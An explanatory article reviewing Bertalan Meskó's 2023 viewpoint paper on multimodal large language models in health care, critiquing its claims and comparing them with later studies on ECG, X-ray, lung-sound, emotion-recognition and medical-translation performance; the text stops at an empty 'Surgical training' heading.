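# Bertalan Meskó's 2023 paper on multimodal large language models in health care

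## What the paper is and what it argues

*The Impact of Multimodal Large Language Models on Health Care's Future* is a short opinion article by the physician Bertalan Meskó. It concerns AI systems that can work with pictures, sound and video as well as text, and what they might do for doctors and patients. The Journal of Medical Internet Research, a peer-reviewed journal on digital health, published it on 2 November 2023. Meskó's main forecast is that these systems could become the "gateway" through which health professionals use medical AI.

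Meskó holds a PhD in genomics and directs The Medical Futurist Institute in Budapest, where he writes about how technologies from science fiction might reach the clinic. According to the European Patent Office's profile, *Bertalan Meskó*, he is also a private professor at Semmelweis Medical School and a certified "Superforecaster" for the Good Judgment Project, which scores people on how well they predict events. Nobody could score this article's predictions that way, because it gives no probabilities and no dates by which they should have come true.

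The journal published the paper as a Viewpoint. JMIR Publications' guide for authors, *Article Types*, describes a Viewpoint as a peer-reviewed opinion article that supports its messages with published evidence. Viewpoints do not typically include original data, and authors may not use headings such as "Methods" or "Results". Meskó reports no experiment, survey or patient records. He supports his argument with four imaginary conversations between a model and its users, and with 17 references, five of them to work he wrote or co-wrote. The two reviewers had no results to check, so they could judge only whether the opinion was reasonable and well supported.

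### Terms

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that has learned from large amounts of text to interpret and produce language. ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI launched in November 2022, runs on one. A modality is a kind of data, such as text, images, sound or video. A multimodal LLM, which Meskó abbreviates to M-LLM, takes in more than one modality and sometimes produces more than one. He sorts the material into five "content types": text, images, sound, video and full documents. Documents are a slightly odd separate category, since they are mostly text with some pictures.

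Meskó contrasts multimodal models with specialised medical AI, meaning tools that do one narrow task on one kind of data, such as finding signs of disease in photographs of the retina. He calls these tools unimodal, using one word for two different limits. A tool may be narrow because it accepts only X-rays, or because it detects only one disease in them. A model that accepts every kind of data removes the first limit, but it may still be poor at recognising most diseases.

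### The argument

Meskó starts by observing that medicine is multimodal. Text-only models could already write up a consultation or fill in an insurance form, but clinicians also look at images and talk with patients at the bedside. In *The Healthcare Vision of ChatGPT-4o and Multimodal LLMs* (2025), an updated popular version of the argument on his website, he likens a unimodal model to a runner and a doctor to a pentathlete, who has to do well in several events to win.

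Regulators around the world had cleared a few hundred AI-based medical tools when Meskó wrote, and a patent study he co-wrote led him to expect thousands more. He describes each approved tool as trained on a narrow set of data, often for a single condition or type of scan, and limited to one purpose. He finds this narrow focus understandable, given how hard and expensive it is to bring a medical tool into practice, but still regards it as a major barrier to the wide adoption of AI.

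An M-LLM could combine what these tools handle separately. In one of Meskó's examples, a patient types that a cough has lasted two weeks, uploads a photograph of an inflamed throat and adds a recording of the cough. The model combines all three, suggests a respiratory infection and advises the patient to see a professional. In another example, the M-LLM takes a finding from a radiology AI, enters it in the patient's electronic record and matches it with the relevant guideline.

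Meskó uses the word "gateway" for both jobs and never chooses between them. He writes that M-LLMs "could challenge the current state of specialized AI tools in medicine", which implies that the general model would do the reading itself. He also worries about how to build approved tools into an M-LLM without reducing their accuracy, which implies that the tools would stay. The popular version leans towards keeping the tools, with the M-LLM as a "central hub" that would, for instance, let a cardiologist use software that only radiologists can open today.

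An M-LLM that reads the scan itself has to do so as well as the specialised tool, while one that relies on specialised tools has to call the right one and pass on its result without distorting it. A model could be good at one of these and bad at the other.

Meskó seems to have moved the gateway idea to the front late in the process, because the gateway sentence in the published abstract is missing from the abstract of his preprint, the version from before peer review. The idea itself is older. The hub already appears in The Medical Futurist's *Why It Is Important To Understand Multimodal Large Language Models In Healthcare*, an early version of the popular article. The host of This Week Health, a health technology podcast, gave that article's date as 5 September 2023.

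Meskó then describes the obstacles, from scarce training data to missing regulation, and calls for work to start at once. He says medical schools should teach the basics of data science, AI ethics and prompt engineering (wording instructions to an LLM), and suggests that understanding AI could matter as much to future physicians as anatomy or biochemistry. He also wants regulators to define how accurate the models must be for each use, and researchers to run clinical trials, planned in advance, to find out whether the models improve on current care.

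Meskó had made parts of this case before. In July, Meskó and Topol (2023) argued for regulation in *The imperative for regulatory oversight of large language models*. Eric Topol also commented on the draft of the M-LLM article. Meskó (2023) made the case for prompt engineering in *Prompt Engineering as an Important Emerging Skill for Medical Professionals*.

Meskó concludes that AI should augment health professionals rather than replace them, because the human touch in medicine is irreplaceable. A few paragraphs earlier, he suggests that M-LLMs "could finally fill in the health care HR gap", meaning the shortage of staff. The two claims are compatible if the models only free up existing staff's time, but he does not say how much time that would be or whether it would be enough to cover the shortage.

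### Hypothetical models that already existed

Meskó submitted the article on 18 September 2023. He received the reviewers' comments on 5 October and returned a revised version on 10 October, which the journal accepted on 12 October. During those weeks, ChatGPT changed in a way directly relevant to his subject.

Meskó writes that LLMs handled only text until March 2023, when GPT-4, the successor to the model behind the first ChatGPT, came out. This matches OpenAI's announcement but is wrong about what people could use. OpenAI presented GPT-4 as a model that accepts images on 14 March, and the software developer Simon Willison (2023) quoted the announcement in a blog post dated the same day. But OpenAI described image input as a research preview that was "not publicly available", and was preparing it with a single partner. ChatGPT subscribers could use GPT-4 only with text.

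Image input reached paying ChatGPT users about half a year after GPT-4's release in March. OpenAI's *ChatGPT can now see, hear, and speak* (2023), dated 25 September, promised it to them over the following two weeks, and ETCentric's *ChatGPT Goes Multimodal* (2023) reported on 11 October that the rollout was starting. Meskó submitted his manuscript a week before OpenAI announced the feature, and the journal accepted it while the feature was reaching users, but the published text mentions only March. The early popular version in The Medical Futurist was more careful. It classed GPT-4 as unimodal and said the model could analyse images only through its API, the connection that programmers use. This still overstated access, because in March OpenAI had limited ordinary API customers to text as well.

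Meskó introduces M-LLMs as "hypothetical models", yet in his conclusions he cites several that researchers had already built. Med-PaLM Multimodal, from Google, handles clinical text, medical images and genetic data. Med-Flamingo adapts a general model for images and text to medicine, and ELIXR connects a language model to a system that reads chest X-rays. According to the dates in his reference list, all three were public as preprints before he submitted the paper.

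The two descriptions can be partly reconciled. None of the 2023 models Meskó cites covered all five of his content types, and the prototypes, as he presents them, handled neither sound nor video, so in that sense the full M-LLM was still hypothetical. But he also claims that M-LLMs have "already been shown to contribute to the practice of medicine", which his references do not support. They are research preprints, and the one result he quotes, from Med-PaLM Multimodal, comes from a comparison of reports on old chest X-rays and involved no patients under treatment.

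When discussing how to link hospital software, Meskó also shifts from saying what M-LLMs could do to saying what they "can" do and "have the ability" to do, but he names no hospital where one had done it. Readers therefore can't rely on his wording to tell forecasts from reports of what was working in November 2023.

### The claim of a billion users

In the article's opening sentence, Meskó wrongly states that ChatGPT drew "more than 1 billion unique users within 90 days" of its launch. His only reference is OpenAI (2022), the post that introduced ChatGPT, which contains no user numbers. It could not have included the correct 90-day figure because it was published in 2022 and the 90 days ran until 28 February 2023.

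Estimates from the time are far lower. Reuters' *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (2023) reported an estimate by the bank UBS of 100 million monthly users in January, and one by the web traffic firm Similarweb of about 13 million unique visitors on an average day. Similarweb's *ChatGPT Topped 1 Billion Visits in February* put that month's unique visitors at 153 million.

Even those figures may be too high, because Similarweb estimates traffic from outside the companies it measures. Willison (2023) put more trust in a press report of more than 30 million users two months after launch, which cited two people with knowledge of the numbers. Meskó's billion is six to seven times the highest of these figures and roughly thirty times the lowest.

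Judging by Similarweb's headline, Meskó probably got his billion by mistaking visits for users. Those 153 million visitors made more than 1 billion visits in February, and the last day of February was ChatGPT's ninetieth. This is a guess, but both the number and the date match his sentence.

Meskó's prompt-engineering tutorial, which the same journal published on 4 October 2023, gives the usual figure of over 100 million users in two months. Eysenbach, the founder of the journal's publisher, had also reported 57 million users in the first month and 100 million by January 2023 in *The Role of ChatGPT, Generative Language Models, and Artificial Intelligence*. The figure of a billion was already in the preprint abstract, so both reviewers and the editors missed it.

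OpenAI eventually reached the number, but it took more than three and a half years rather than 90 days. In the summer of 2026, the company announced more than 1 billion active users across all its products, CTV News reported. In *A milestone in expanding access to AI*, OpenAI claims more than 1 billion weekly users for ChatGPT alone.

Meskó's argument doesn't depend on the user figure. ChatGPT's growth would have been extraordinary with a tenth as many users, and the case for multimodal models in medicine would stand even if growth had been slow. The error is still a reason to check his other references before relying on them. Similar figures appear elsewhere in the medical literature. *ChatGPT in Medical Education*, a bibliometric study from 2025, reports more than 1 billion monthly users within four months of release. *Exploring Artificial Intelligence's Potential to Enhance Conventional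 Anticancer Drug Development*, also from 2025, gives over 1 billion by March 2023. It cites other medical papers for that number, so the error did not spread only through Meskó's paper.

### Reception

In June 2026, the journal's list of works citing Meskó's article contained 121 journal articles, 16 book entries and 16 conference papers. The book count may be slightly inflated, since one entry from a handbook on human-centred AI appears three times.

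Only about a fifth of the 121 journal papers have "multimodal" in their titles. Most of the others concern LLMs or AI in medicine more broadly, which suggests that many authors cite Meskó as background rather than for his thesis. A large share are reviews and surveys, on subjects from critical care to dentistry. Another large group tests chatbots on questions from a single specialty, such as laryngeal cancer, thyroid disease, hand surgery or the dosing of medicines for children. Other papers cover ethics, privacy and regulation, and a few are from well outside medicine, including one on a table tennis coaching system and one on a phishing detector.

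None of the titles on the list indicates a rebuttal. Of the two items labelled as commentaries, one responds to another team's review of ChatGPT in medicine, and the other combines a commentary with a rapid review of AI in healthcare education. Some titles sound sceptical, such as "Hype, reality, or hyperreality?", from a 2023 article on generative AI in personalised medicine, or "boon or burden", from a 2025 article on large multimodal models in poorer countries. Papers on the list may still disagree with Meskó's article in their text, but open controversy about it would probably have shown up in some of the titles.

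A few of the citing works test his forecast. Lee and colleagues (2025), for example, compared how well a multimodal LLM and a dedicated AI tool detect heart attacks from images of electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. Meskó's article leaves open whether general models or specialised tools will do better.

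## Reading images, sounds and video with one model

Meskó lists what a model could do with each of his five content types. With images, he expects an M-LLM to read handwritten prescriptions, assess X-rays and other scans, analyse photographs of skin lesions, identify diseases on pathology slides (thin slices of tissue viewed under a microscope) and detect retinal disease. With sound, it could analyse coughs, find abnormalities in heart and lung sounds and diagnose sleep apnoea, in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep. It might also pick up signs of illness or emotion in a patient's voice.

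With video, the model could follow a patient's progress in physiotherapy, assist surgeons, and recognise Parkinson's disease or epilepsy from tremors, seizures or changes in gait. With full documents, it could review research literature, track outbreaks through public health reports and write summaries that patients understand.

Meskó doesn't rank these uses by difficulty or say which he expects first, though they differ a lot. Most of the document work needs only text, which LLMs could already handle. He also lists translating speech into sign language as a use of sound, although the hard part would be producing the hand movements.

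### The cough example

Meskó's example of the patient with a cough is his fullest account of how a model would combine several kinds of data. The model first reads the typed message, then looks for inflammation in the photograph of the throat, and then identifies the cough's characteristics in the recording. It then draws on its medical knowledge to reach a preliminary assessment, a respiratory infection, and sends the patient to a professional. It could also write a short report on the symptoms and its findings from the photo and recording.

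This is a weak demonstration of multimodality, because the typed message is nearly enough on its own. A text-only model would probably give the same answer, that a two-week cough suggests a respiratory infection and warrants a visit to the doctor. The photo and the recording would be useful only if they changed that answer, for instance if the recording contained the typical gasp of whooping cough.

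### From pixels to tokens

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers that it calculates with for each one. For photos and recordings, the model needs an encoder, a part that turns images or sounds into lists of numbers the language model can use. *Performance of Vision-Enabled Large Language Models in Image-Based Electrocardiogram Interpretation* (Soubh, Rasenack and colleagues, 2026) describes the version of GPT-4 that accepts images as an LLM with an added visual encoder.

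The Vision Transformer is an image encoder that Google researchers introduced in 2020. A common version cuts an image of 224 × 224 pixels into patches of 16 × 16 pixels, which gives 14 rows of 14 patches, or 196. Each patch has 256 pixels with three colour values each, so it starts out as 768 numbers. The encoder multiplies these by weights it learned in training and adds a code for the patch's position. It then relates the patches to one another over many layers, so that the numbers for each patch also reflect its surroundings. In many models, a connecting layer then converts the 196 lists of numbers into the format of the language model's text tokens.

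Sound can go through a similar process. The software first turns the recording into a spectrogram, a picture of how loud each pitch is at each moment, and the encoder then processes slices of it. In the cough example, the model would receive one sequence with about a dozen tokens from the typed sentence, 196 from the photo and more from the recording. It would process them all together, whereas Meskó describes three separate readings followed by a conclusion.

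Meskó is therefore wrong to define tokens as "textual units". The 196 image tokens contain no words, and the model can use the photo of the throat without first describing it in writing. ELIXR, one of the prototypes he cites, has "radiology vision encoders" in its title. Turning a scan into text first would lose far more information than encoding it directly, much as a radiologist would miss details if they had to diagnose from a description over the phone.

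Meskó's worry that conversion loses detail is still reasonable, and much of the loss can happen before the encoder processes the image. A 2,048 × 2,048 X-ray has about 4.2 million pixels. Shrinking it to 224 × 224 leaves about 50,000, so each new pixel averages roughly 84 of the original ones. This averaging can erase a hairline fracture only a few pixels wide.

Larger inputs reduce this loss but produce more tokens. At 1,024 × 1,024 pixels, only four original pixels merge into one, but patches of the same size give 4,096 tokens. Many current models accept images of about this size or larger, and some cut large images into tiles and encode each one separately. In a November 2026 test on pathology slides, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CaseScope*, supplied images of up to 1,024 pixels on the longer side. This is much better than 224 pixels but still a small fraction of a complete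 digital slide, so the researchers used fields that pathologists had selected.

Video multiplies the number of tokens again. At 196 tokens a frame, ten seconds of video at 30 frames a second take 58,800 tokens. Using one frame a second cuts that to 1,960, but that is too few frames to measure the tremor in Parkinson's disease, which typically has four to six beats a second. Meskó's forecast about tremors therefore depends on how many frames the model receives as well as how well it interprets them.

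### An early result from chest X-rays

Meskó quotes a July 2023 test of Med-PaLM Multimodal in which clinicians compared reports on 246 chest X-rays side by side and preferred the model's report to the radiologist's in up to 40.50% of cases. He writes that clinicians "expressed a pairwise preference over reports produced by radiologists" but doesn't say that the reports they preferred were the model's.

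Clinicians preferred the model's report at most about four times in ten. That was impressive for 2023, but the figure doesn't measure accuracy, because clinicians can prefer a report that is wrong. The model is now more than three years old, and the result is mainly of historical interest.

### Heart attacks on electrocardiograms

Meskó forecast that M-LLMs "could challenge" specialised medical AI. Two studies of electrocardiograms (ECGs) tested this directly by giving general models and a specialised tool the same images. Both report the AUC, the probability that a tool gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

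Lee, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Diagnostic Performance of a Multimodal Large Language Model*, used 928 ECG images from a public collection in Pakistan, 239 of them from patients having a heart attack. They cropped the images to the traces and asked each general model how likely a heart attack was. The specialised tool was ECG Buddy, which Korean regulators have approved. At least one author is affiliated with its maker, ARPI, so the company had an interest in the result.

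Akar, Kokulu and Sert (2026), in *ECG-based detection of occlusion myocardial infarction*, used only 36 ECGs, but the set was harder. All came from patients sent for emergency imaging of the heart's arteries, which confirmed a blockage in 24 of them. The specialised tool was Queen of Hearts, a neural network for finding such blockages. Five emergency specialists also read the ECGs, and the researchers used their majority vote.

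| Study | Reader | AUC | Heart attacks found | Other cases correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | GPT-4o (November 2024 version) | 0.57 | 36% | 76% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro (May 2025 version) | 0.52 | 97% | 6% |
| | ECG Buddy | 0.99 | 97% | 97% |
| Akar and colleagues | ChatGPT 5.2 (December 2025) | 0.81 | 54% | 92% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | 0.62 | 58% | 50% |
| | Queen of Hearts | 0.96 | 96% | 67% |
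| | Emergency specialists | – | 67% | 92% |

The general models did very badly in the first study. Gemini 2.5 Pro found nearly every heart attack only because it reported one for nearly everybody. GPT-4o was right in 66% of cases, but a tool that always answered "no heart attack" would have been right in 74%.

Two clinicians also checked a sample of the models' explanations and judged 2 of 40 from GPT-4o and 12 of 37 from Gemini fully correct. The researchers chose about as many wrong diagnoses as right ones for the sample, so these shares don't apply to all 928 ECGs. But at least 18 of the 20 correct diagnoses in GPT-4o's sample came with a flawed explanation.

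ChatGPT 5.2 did much better in the second study. Its overall accuracy was 67%, compared with 75% for emergency specialists and 58% for doctors still in training. The two studies used different ECGs, so the rise from 0.57 to 0.81 isn't a direct measure of improvement. But the second set was probably harder, so real progress seems likely.

Queen of Hearts was still clearly better at detecting blocked arteries, which matters most in an emergency. It missed one of 24, while ChatGPT missed 11. That difference was statistically significant, but the difference in AUC was not (p = 0.087), which is unsurprising with 36 ECGs. Queen of Hearts' higher sensitivity came with more false alarms, four among the 12 patients without a blockage, compared with one for ChatGPT.

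The general models were also inconsistent, often giving different answers when Akar and colleagues submitted the same ECG five times in separate chats. Gemini 3 Pro's stated confidence averaged 94% when it was right and 93% when it was wrong, so a doctor could not have used its stated confidence to spot the errors.

Both specialised tools worked from pictures of the traces, as the general models did, so the pictures contained enough detail, at least before each company's software processed them. The general models may have lost that detail while shrinking or encoding the image, or kept it and failed to interpret it. These studies can't show which happened. Lee and colleagues set GPT-4o's image detail to "high", which makes careless shrinking a less likely cause.

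Training a language model on ECGs doesn't guarantee that it will read them well. Soubh and colleagues tested six general models available in August 2025 and two language models with special ECG training, using nine questions about each of 70 hospital ECGs. They measured balanced accuracy, on which a model can't score well by always choosing the most common answer. The general models scored between 50% and 62%, and none found more than one of nine cases of atrial fibrillation, a common irregular heartbeat. The ECG-trained models scored 56% and 64%. The higher-scoring one was far better than the general models at some tasks, such as recognising extra beats, but its overall lead over ChatGPT-5 was small.

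### Lung sounds

The evidence on sound is thinner and older. In *Evaluating few-shot prompting for spectrogram-based lung sound classification*, Dietrich, McShannon and Rzepka (2026) asked GPT-4o to sort 6,898 breathing cycles from 126 people into four groups: crackles, wheezes, both or normal. The model got 32% right, and 36% when the researchers first showed it labelled examples. Random guessing would get 25% right, and answering "normal" every time would get 53%, the share of cycles that were normal. Networks trained for this task usually reach 50 to 90%.

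GPT-4o received spectrograms as image files, not audio, so the experiment measures how well a model from August 2024 reads an unusual kind of chart. It is a poor test of Meskó's forecast, which was about models that take in sound directly. A model with a good sound encoder might or might not do much better.

### Difficult scans

Progress is easier to see in radiology, where one group has repeated its test as new models came out. The CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India built the test, Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE), from 50 difficult X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans. In September 2025, qualified radiologists diagnosed 83% of them correctly, trainees 45%, and the best model, GPT-5, 30%. Two months later, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) reported in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* that Google's new model scored 51% through its web interface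 and averaged 57% over three runs through the API with more time to reason.

The gain was large for a two-month period, and the model correctly identified an appendicitis that GPT-5 had mistaken for a different bowel problem. But the researchers had deliberately chosen difficult cases, so the scores are weak evidence of how the models would perform on routine scans.

In 2026 the lab released RadLE 2.0, which tested 16 models on 200 cases, and began to score confidence as well as accuracy. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, a confident correct answer earns full points, a confident wrong answer loses the same number, and "I don't know" scores zero. A model that was always fully confident and right in 70% of cases would score 800 of the 2,000 points. It could get the same score by confidently answering 80 cases correctly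 and saying "I don't know" to the other 120.

The radiologists scored 988.7 points, and the best model, Claude Fable 5 from 2026, scored 758. The older Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model and nearly matched the radiologists' accuracy, though it had trailed them by at least 26 percentage points on the first set. Because the same model took both sets, the smaller gap on the second presumably comes from the different cases, readers or scoring and shouldn't count as progress.

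Models with special medical training did worse than the leading general models on RadLE 2.0. They tried to answer almost every case and were often confidently wrong. But Harrison.ai, which sells radiology software, says its radiology model, Harrison.Rad 1.5, was the only one to pass a section of the exam that certifies British radiologists, while the general models it tested failed. Axis Imaging News carried the announcement. The company was testing its own product and chose the test. The two results don't settle whether medical training gives a language model an advantage in radiology.

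### Whether the models use the image

A correct answer to a question about an image doesn't prove that the model used the image. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, gave four general models from 2025 the questions from six standard tests, three of them medical, without the pictures and videos. The models kept on average 70–80% of their usual accuracy, and the medical tests were among the easiest to answer this way. The researchers also trained a small text-only model on the questions from a chest X-ray test. On new questions from the same test, it beat every multimodal model, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

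When the researchers asked about pictures they had never attached, the models described them in confident detail more than 60% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro diagnosed heart attacks and skin cancers from images that didn't exist. If the throat photo in Meskó's example failed to upload, a model like this might report the inflammation anyway, and the patient would have no reason to doubt it.

High scores without images show that the tests are flawed, but a model that can guess well may still use an image when it has one. The benefit of images also varies by subject. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), images raised accuracy by between 1 and 77 percentage points across ten domains.

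The ECG studies largely avoid this problem because every ECG came with the same text, so only the image could point to the answer. This may partly explain why general models looked so much weaker on ECGs than on popular medical tests.

The newest results are more encouraging. Zhang and colleagues tested 28 open models and four proprietary ones. In one task, the models judged whether statements about the tissue on a slide were true. The proprietary models got 83–93% right, and seeing the images added 10 to 20 percentage points to their scores. The open models typically gained only 3 points. Without the images, even the proprietary models must have scored well above the 50% expected by chance.

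The models' diagnoses were less stable. With ten possible diagnoses to choose from, the best proprietary model was right in 78% of the pathology teaching cases. When the researchers repeated each question with the options in ten different orders, it was right every time in only 62% of the cases.

Models may also use an image without reading all of it. Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, tested seven leading systems on 32 real patient cases and concluded that the models stop reading at the first finding. The sample is small, and one author works for FutrBridge, a company that invites AI developers to test their models on its unpublished cases. The error would still be serious in practice, because a patient with an obvious fracture may also have a tumour.

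### Broad tools for one kind of scan

The strongest challenge to single-disease tools may come from a kind of system Meskó didn't discuss. DAMO RADAR, from Alibaba's research institute and a hospital in Zhejiang, looks for 146 conditions on abdominal CT scans. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reports in *Hinton错了！中国AI登顶Science，全球首个专家级通用影像AI来了* (2026) that it reached an average AUC of 0.91 on the hospital's data and about 0.90 at eight other centres. In a reading test, its average accuracy was higher than that of 23 of 26 radiologists.

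RADAR learned by matching each organ on a scan with the sentences about that organ in existing hospital reports, so doctors didn't have to label the scans by hand. It compares the scan with phrases for the presence and absence of each condition, and marks suspicious areas on a heat map. It isn't a chatbot and doesn't write an opinion.

RADAR accepts only one kind of scan, so Meskó would have to class it as "unimodal" along with the narrow tools, but that term doesn't reflect that it covers more conditions than many of them combined. This breadth is new, since the institute's earlier tools each handled one cancer and every additional disease took two to three years of work. With RADAR, a hospital can get wider coverage without waiting for an M-LLM to read scans as well as a specialised network does. The single-disease tools still have some uses. PANDA, for example, searches for pancreatic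 cancer on CT scans taken without contrast dye, while RADAR works on scans taken with it.

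## The model as go-between for doctors, patients and hospital software

Meskó expects an M-LLM to read scans correctly and to converse with people who may act on its answers. In his four imaginary dialogues, it talks with a doctor, a patient or a trainee.

### Remote diagnosis

In the first dialogue, a rural health care provider gives the symptoms and brief medical history of a patient with persistent abdominal pain and asks for a list of possible causes. The model names only one, gallstones, and suggests an ultrasound to confirm it, and the provider decides what to do next.

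Meskó introduces this scene as one that combines text with medical images, but it contains no image. The first would be the ultrasound, which has not been done yet. As in the cough example, a text-only chatbot could have given the same reply, or a better one that included the list the provider had asked for.

Google has since tested a research system that goes further by interviewing the patient itself. *Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning* (Saab, Freyberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of this system, AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), that holds diagnostic conversations by text chat. It keeps a running profile of the patient, including a list of missing information, and requests a photo or an ECG when one would help. In 105 scenarios, actors playing patients chatted with AMIE or with a primary care doctor and sent skin photos, ECGs and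 documents. Specialists rated AMIE above the doctors on 7 of 9 measures of how well it handled this material, and on 29 of 32 other measures, including diagnostic accuracy.

Doctors are more used to talking than to typing, so a chat study may underrate them. Nagda, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations*, moved the comparison to live video calls. Their version of AMIE has three parts. One talks to the patient and receives only the last five seconds of video. Another keeps a list of all observations, such as a dry cough at the start of the call, and the third tracks possible diagnoses and plans what to ask next. The last two work in the background, which cuts the average delay before a reply from 21.4 seconds in an earlier design to 2.6 seconds.

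The study used 100 scenarios, with 15 actors and 10 doctors. AMIE's first diagnosis was right in 91% of cases and the doctors' in 77%. On checklists written for each case, AMIE earned 83% of the points and the doctors 68%. The gap was widest for observing and examining the patient (74% to 47%), partly because the doctors often asked about a symptom when they could have asked the patient to demonstrate it. Google built the system and paid for the study, and the doctors averaged only 4.5 years of experience after training.

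Nagda and colleagues also tested AMIE by text chat alone. Video raised its checklist score from 75% to 83%, but its diagnoses were about as accurate without it. This does not fit Meskó's expectation that more kinds of data will give more accurate diagnoses. The researchers point out that the patient's history alone is enough to make the diagnosis in most outpatient visits. But the patients were played by actors, who can't fake a rash, so the study left out some of the cases in which seeing the patient matters most.

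The model also has to interpret video well enough to be useful. In separate automated tests, AMIE scored 24% on recognising tremors, such as those of Parkinson's disease, and 3% on recognising nystagmus, a rapid involuntary movement of the eyes.

There is also some evidence from real patients, which is more useful than the results with actors. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) had a text-only version of AMIE interview patients with urgent concerns at a primary care clinic. The results were less favorable to AMIE than those with actors, but its diagnoses and treatment plans were similar in overall quality to the doctors', even though it had no access to the patients' records.

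### A swollen knee and an anxious voice

In the second dialogue, a patient who had knee surgery a few days earlier uploads a photo of the swollen knee and heart rate data from a wearable, and asks whether to worry. The model replies that the swelling is normal after surgery, but that the raised heart rate and "the anxiety I can detect in your voice" deserve attention. It suggests talking to a physician and offers to book an appointment. The patient asks for a time next week, and the model finds one on Tuesday at 10 am.

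The patient chooses the date based on poor advice from the model. Swelling and a fast heart rate soon after knee surgery can be signs of a blood clot or an infection, and neither can wait a week. The model's replies include no questions about chest pain, breathlessness or fever. Detecting anxiety could even do harm, because it could be mistaken for the cause of the fast heart rate. Meskó presents the exchange as an example of the technology's value and doesn't comment on the delay.

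Models can recognise emotions that actors pose for a camera. *Evaluating the Performance of Large Language Models in Identifying Human Facial Emotions*, published by Nelson and colleagues in npj Digital Medicine in 2025, tested three models on 672 photos of 43 actors. According to *Can AI Read Human Emotions?*, a summary by the international mental health network eMHIC, GPT-4o named the right emotion in 86% of the photos, Gemini 2.0 in 84% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 74%. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 matched human judges. The models had the most trouble with fear, which they mistook for surprise in 36–52% of cases. All three models are now old, and a test on still photos of faces shows little about how well a model recognises anxiety in a voice.

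Piterman, Dery and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI emotion recognition from bodily gestures and vocal tone*, tested voices directly, also with older models. The best of three Gemini models recognised the emotion in 47% of the recordings, and people did so in 45%, so a model can match people and still be wrong more than half the time. On silent gestures, the same model was much better at recognising positive emotions (85%) than negative ones (59%), while people did equally well with both. A model with this bias would tend to miss the patients who most need help.

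Real patients also say very little. Michael, Ellis and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Voice Matter?*, studied calls in which an automated agent followed up with eye patients. About 59% of the patients' replies were one or two words long. In two calls, patients gave the same answer, "Some of the time", but human listeners heard frustration in only one.

The researchers chose 30 calls likely to contain frustration and gave five models single replies from them, as text and as sound. Listeners had marked 39 of the one-word replies as frustrated, and no model found more than four of these from the text. Gemini 2.5 Pro found 23 from the sound when instructed to attend to how the replies were spoken, but only four with the instructions used for text. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a newer model, was slightly less accurate overall with sound than with text. Most of the researchers work for Ufonia, which makes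 such agents.

A model may detect distress in a person's voice without acting on it. In *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen*, Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou (2026) had four commercial voice systems play an emergency dispatcher calling back someone who is crying but says nothing is wrong. All four ended the call routinely in all five runs, although three reliably recognised the distress when the researchers asked about it. Telling the systems to take the caller's voice into account changed the outcome in only one of 40 further runs. Similar instructions helped much more in a test about a frightened bank customer, so the failure isn't inevitable. The study used synthetic voices and a small number of runs.

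In *Almost Human, Except When It Matters*, Mangla (2026) found the same weakness on a larger scale. He wrote 183 scenarios in which the words stay the same but the sound changes what the system should do. Only 11 of 23 systems responded to the sound more than a text-only comparison would have. Most of the leading systems' mistakes involved cues they had detected. Meskó's imaginary model does much the same when it mentions the patient's anxiety and then books a routine appointment.

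### Live translation

In the third dialogue, an English-speaking specialist asks a Spanish-speaking patient about the pain, and the model translates the question. The patient answers "Siento un dolor agudo en el pecho", which the model translates as "I feel a sharp pain in the chest." The specialist makes the medical decisions, but neither the specialist nor the patient can check the translation.

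In the script's notes, Meskó credits the model with "cultural nuance awareness" and "sensitivity to emotional undertones", but both translations are literal and show neither. The Spanish word *agudo* can mean sharp or acute, and a careful interpreter might ask which the patient meant. *Ethical Risks and Structural Implications of AI-Mediated Medical Interpreting* gives a similar example, in which software translates a patient's idiom for chest tightness as "discomfort" rather than "pressure", and a doctor might then take a possible heart problem less seriously.

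Meskó's popular article includes a later version of the dialogue that makes better use of multimodality. The patient points to the lower abdomen without speaking, and the model tells the specialist where the patient is pointing.

Singh, Jaimes Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LingualAI*, compared a translation app with certified interpreters on three scripted conversations from an ear, nose and throat clinic. Nine bilingual clinicians rated the recordings on a five-point scale without knowing which ones used the app. The researchers had decided in advance to count the app as no worse than the interpreters on a given quality if it scored less than 0.30 points below them, allowing for chance.

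The app passed on terminology (0.07 points behind) and meaning (0.13). It failed on clarity (0.50), fluency (1.13), cultural appropriateness (0.39) and prosody, the rhythm and melody of speech (0.59). It was weakest at roughly what Meskó promises in his notes. LingualAI loses tone of voice because it turns speech into text before translating it. A model that processes sound directly could in principle keep it. The clinicians often disagreed, and the university that ran the test also developed the app.

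Scripts are easier to translate than ordinary speech. Feinberg, Lee-Laminack and colleagues (2026), in *Google Translate Voice App vs. Qualified Interpreters*, took 14 passages from recordings of real doctors, with every "um" left in, and had the app and human interpreters translate them into six languages. Other translators translated the results back into English, and an experienced clinician looked for errors that mattered medically, such as "cyst" for "sciatica". The clinician found them in 33.3% of the app's translations and 4.8% of the interpreters'.

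The app's rate was 14.3% for Spanish and Vietnamese together, but 42.9% for Amharic, Arabic, Burmese and Swahili. Interpreters for these four are often harder to find, so the app did worse in the languages for which a clinic is most likely to depend on it. Google Translate is a dedicated translation service rather than a general M-LLM, and a leading 2026 model might do better. But by choosing Spanish, Meskó makes the task look easier than it would be for many patients.

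### Surgical training

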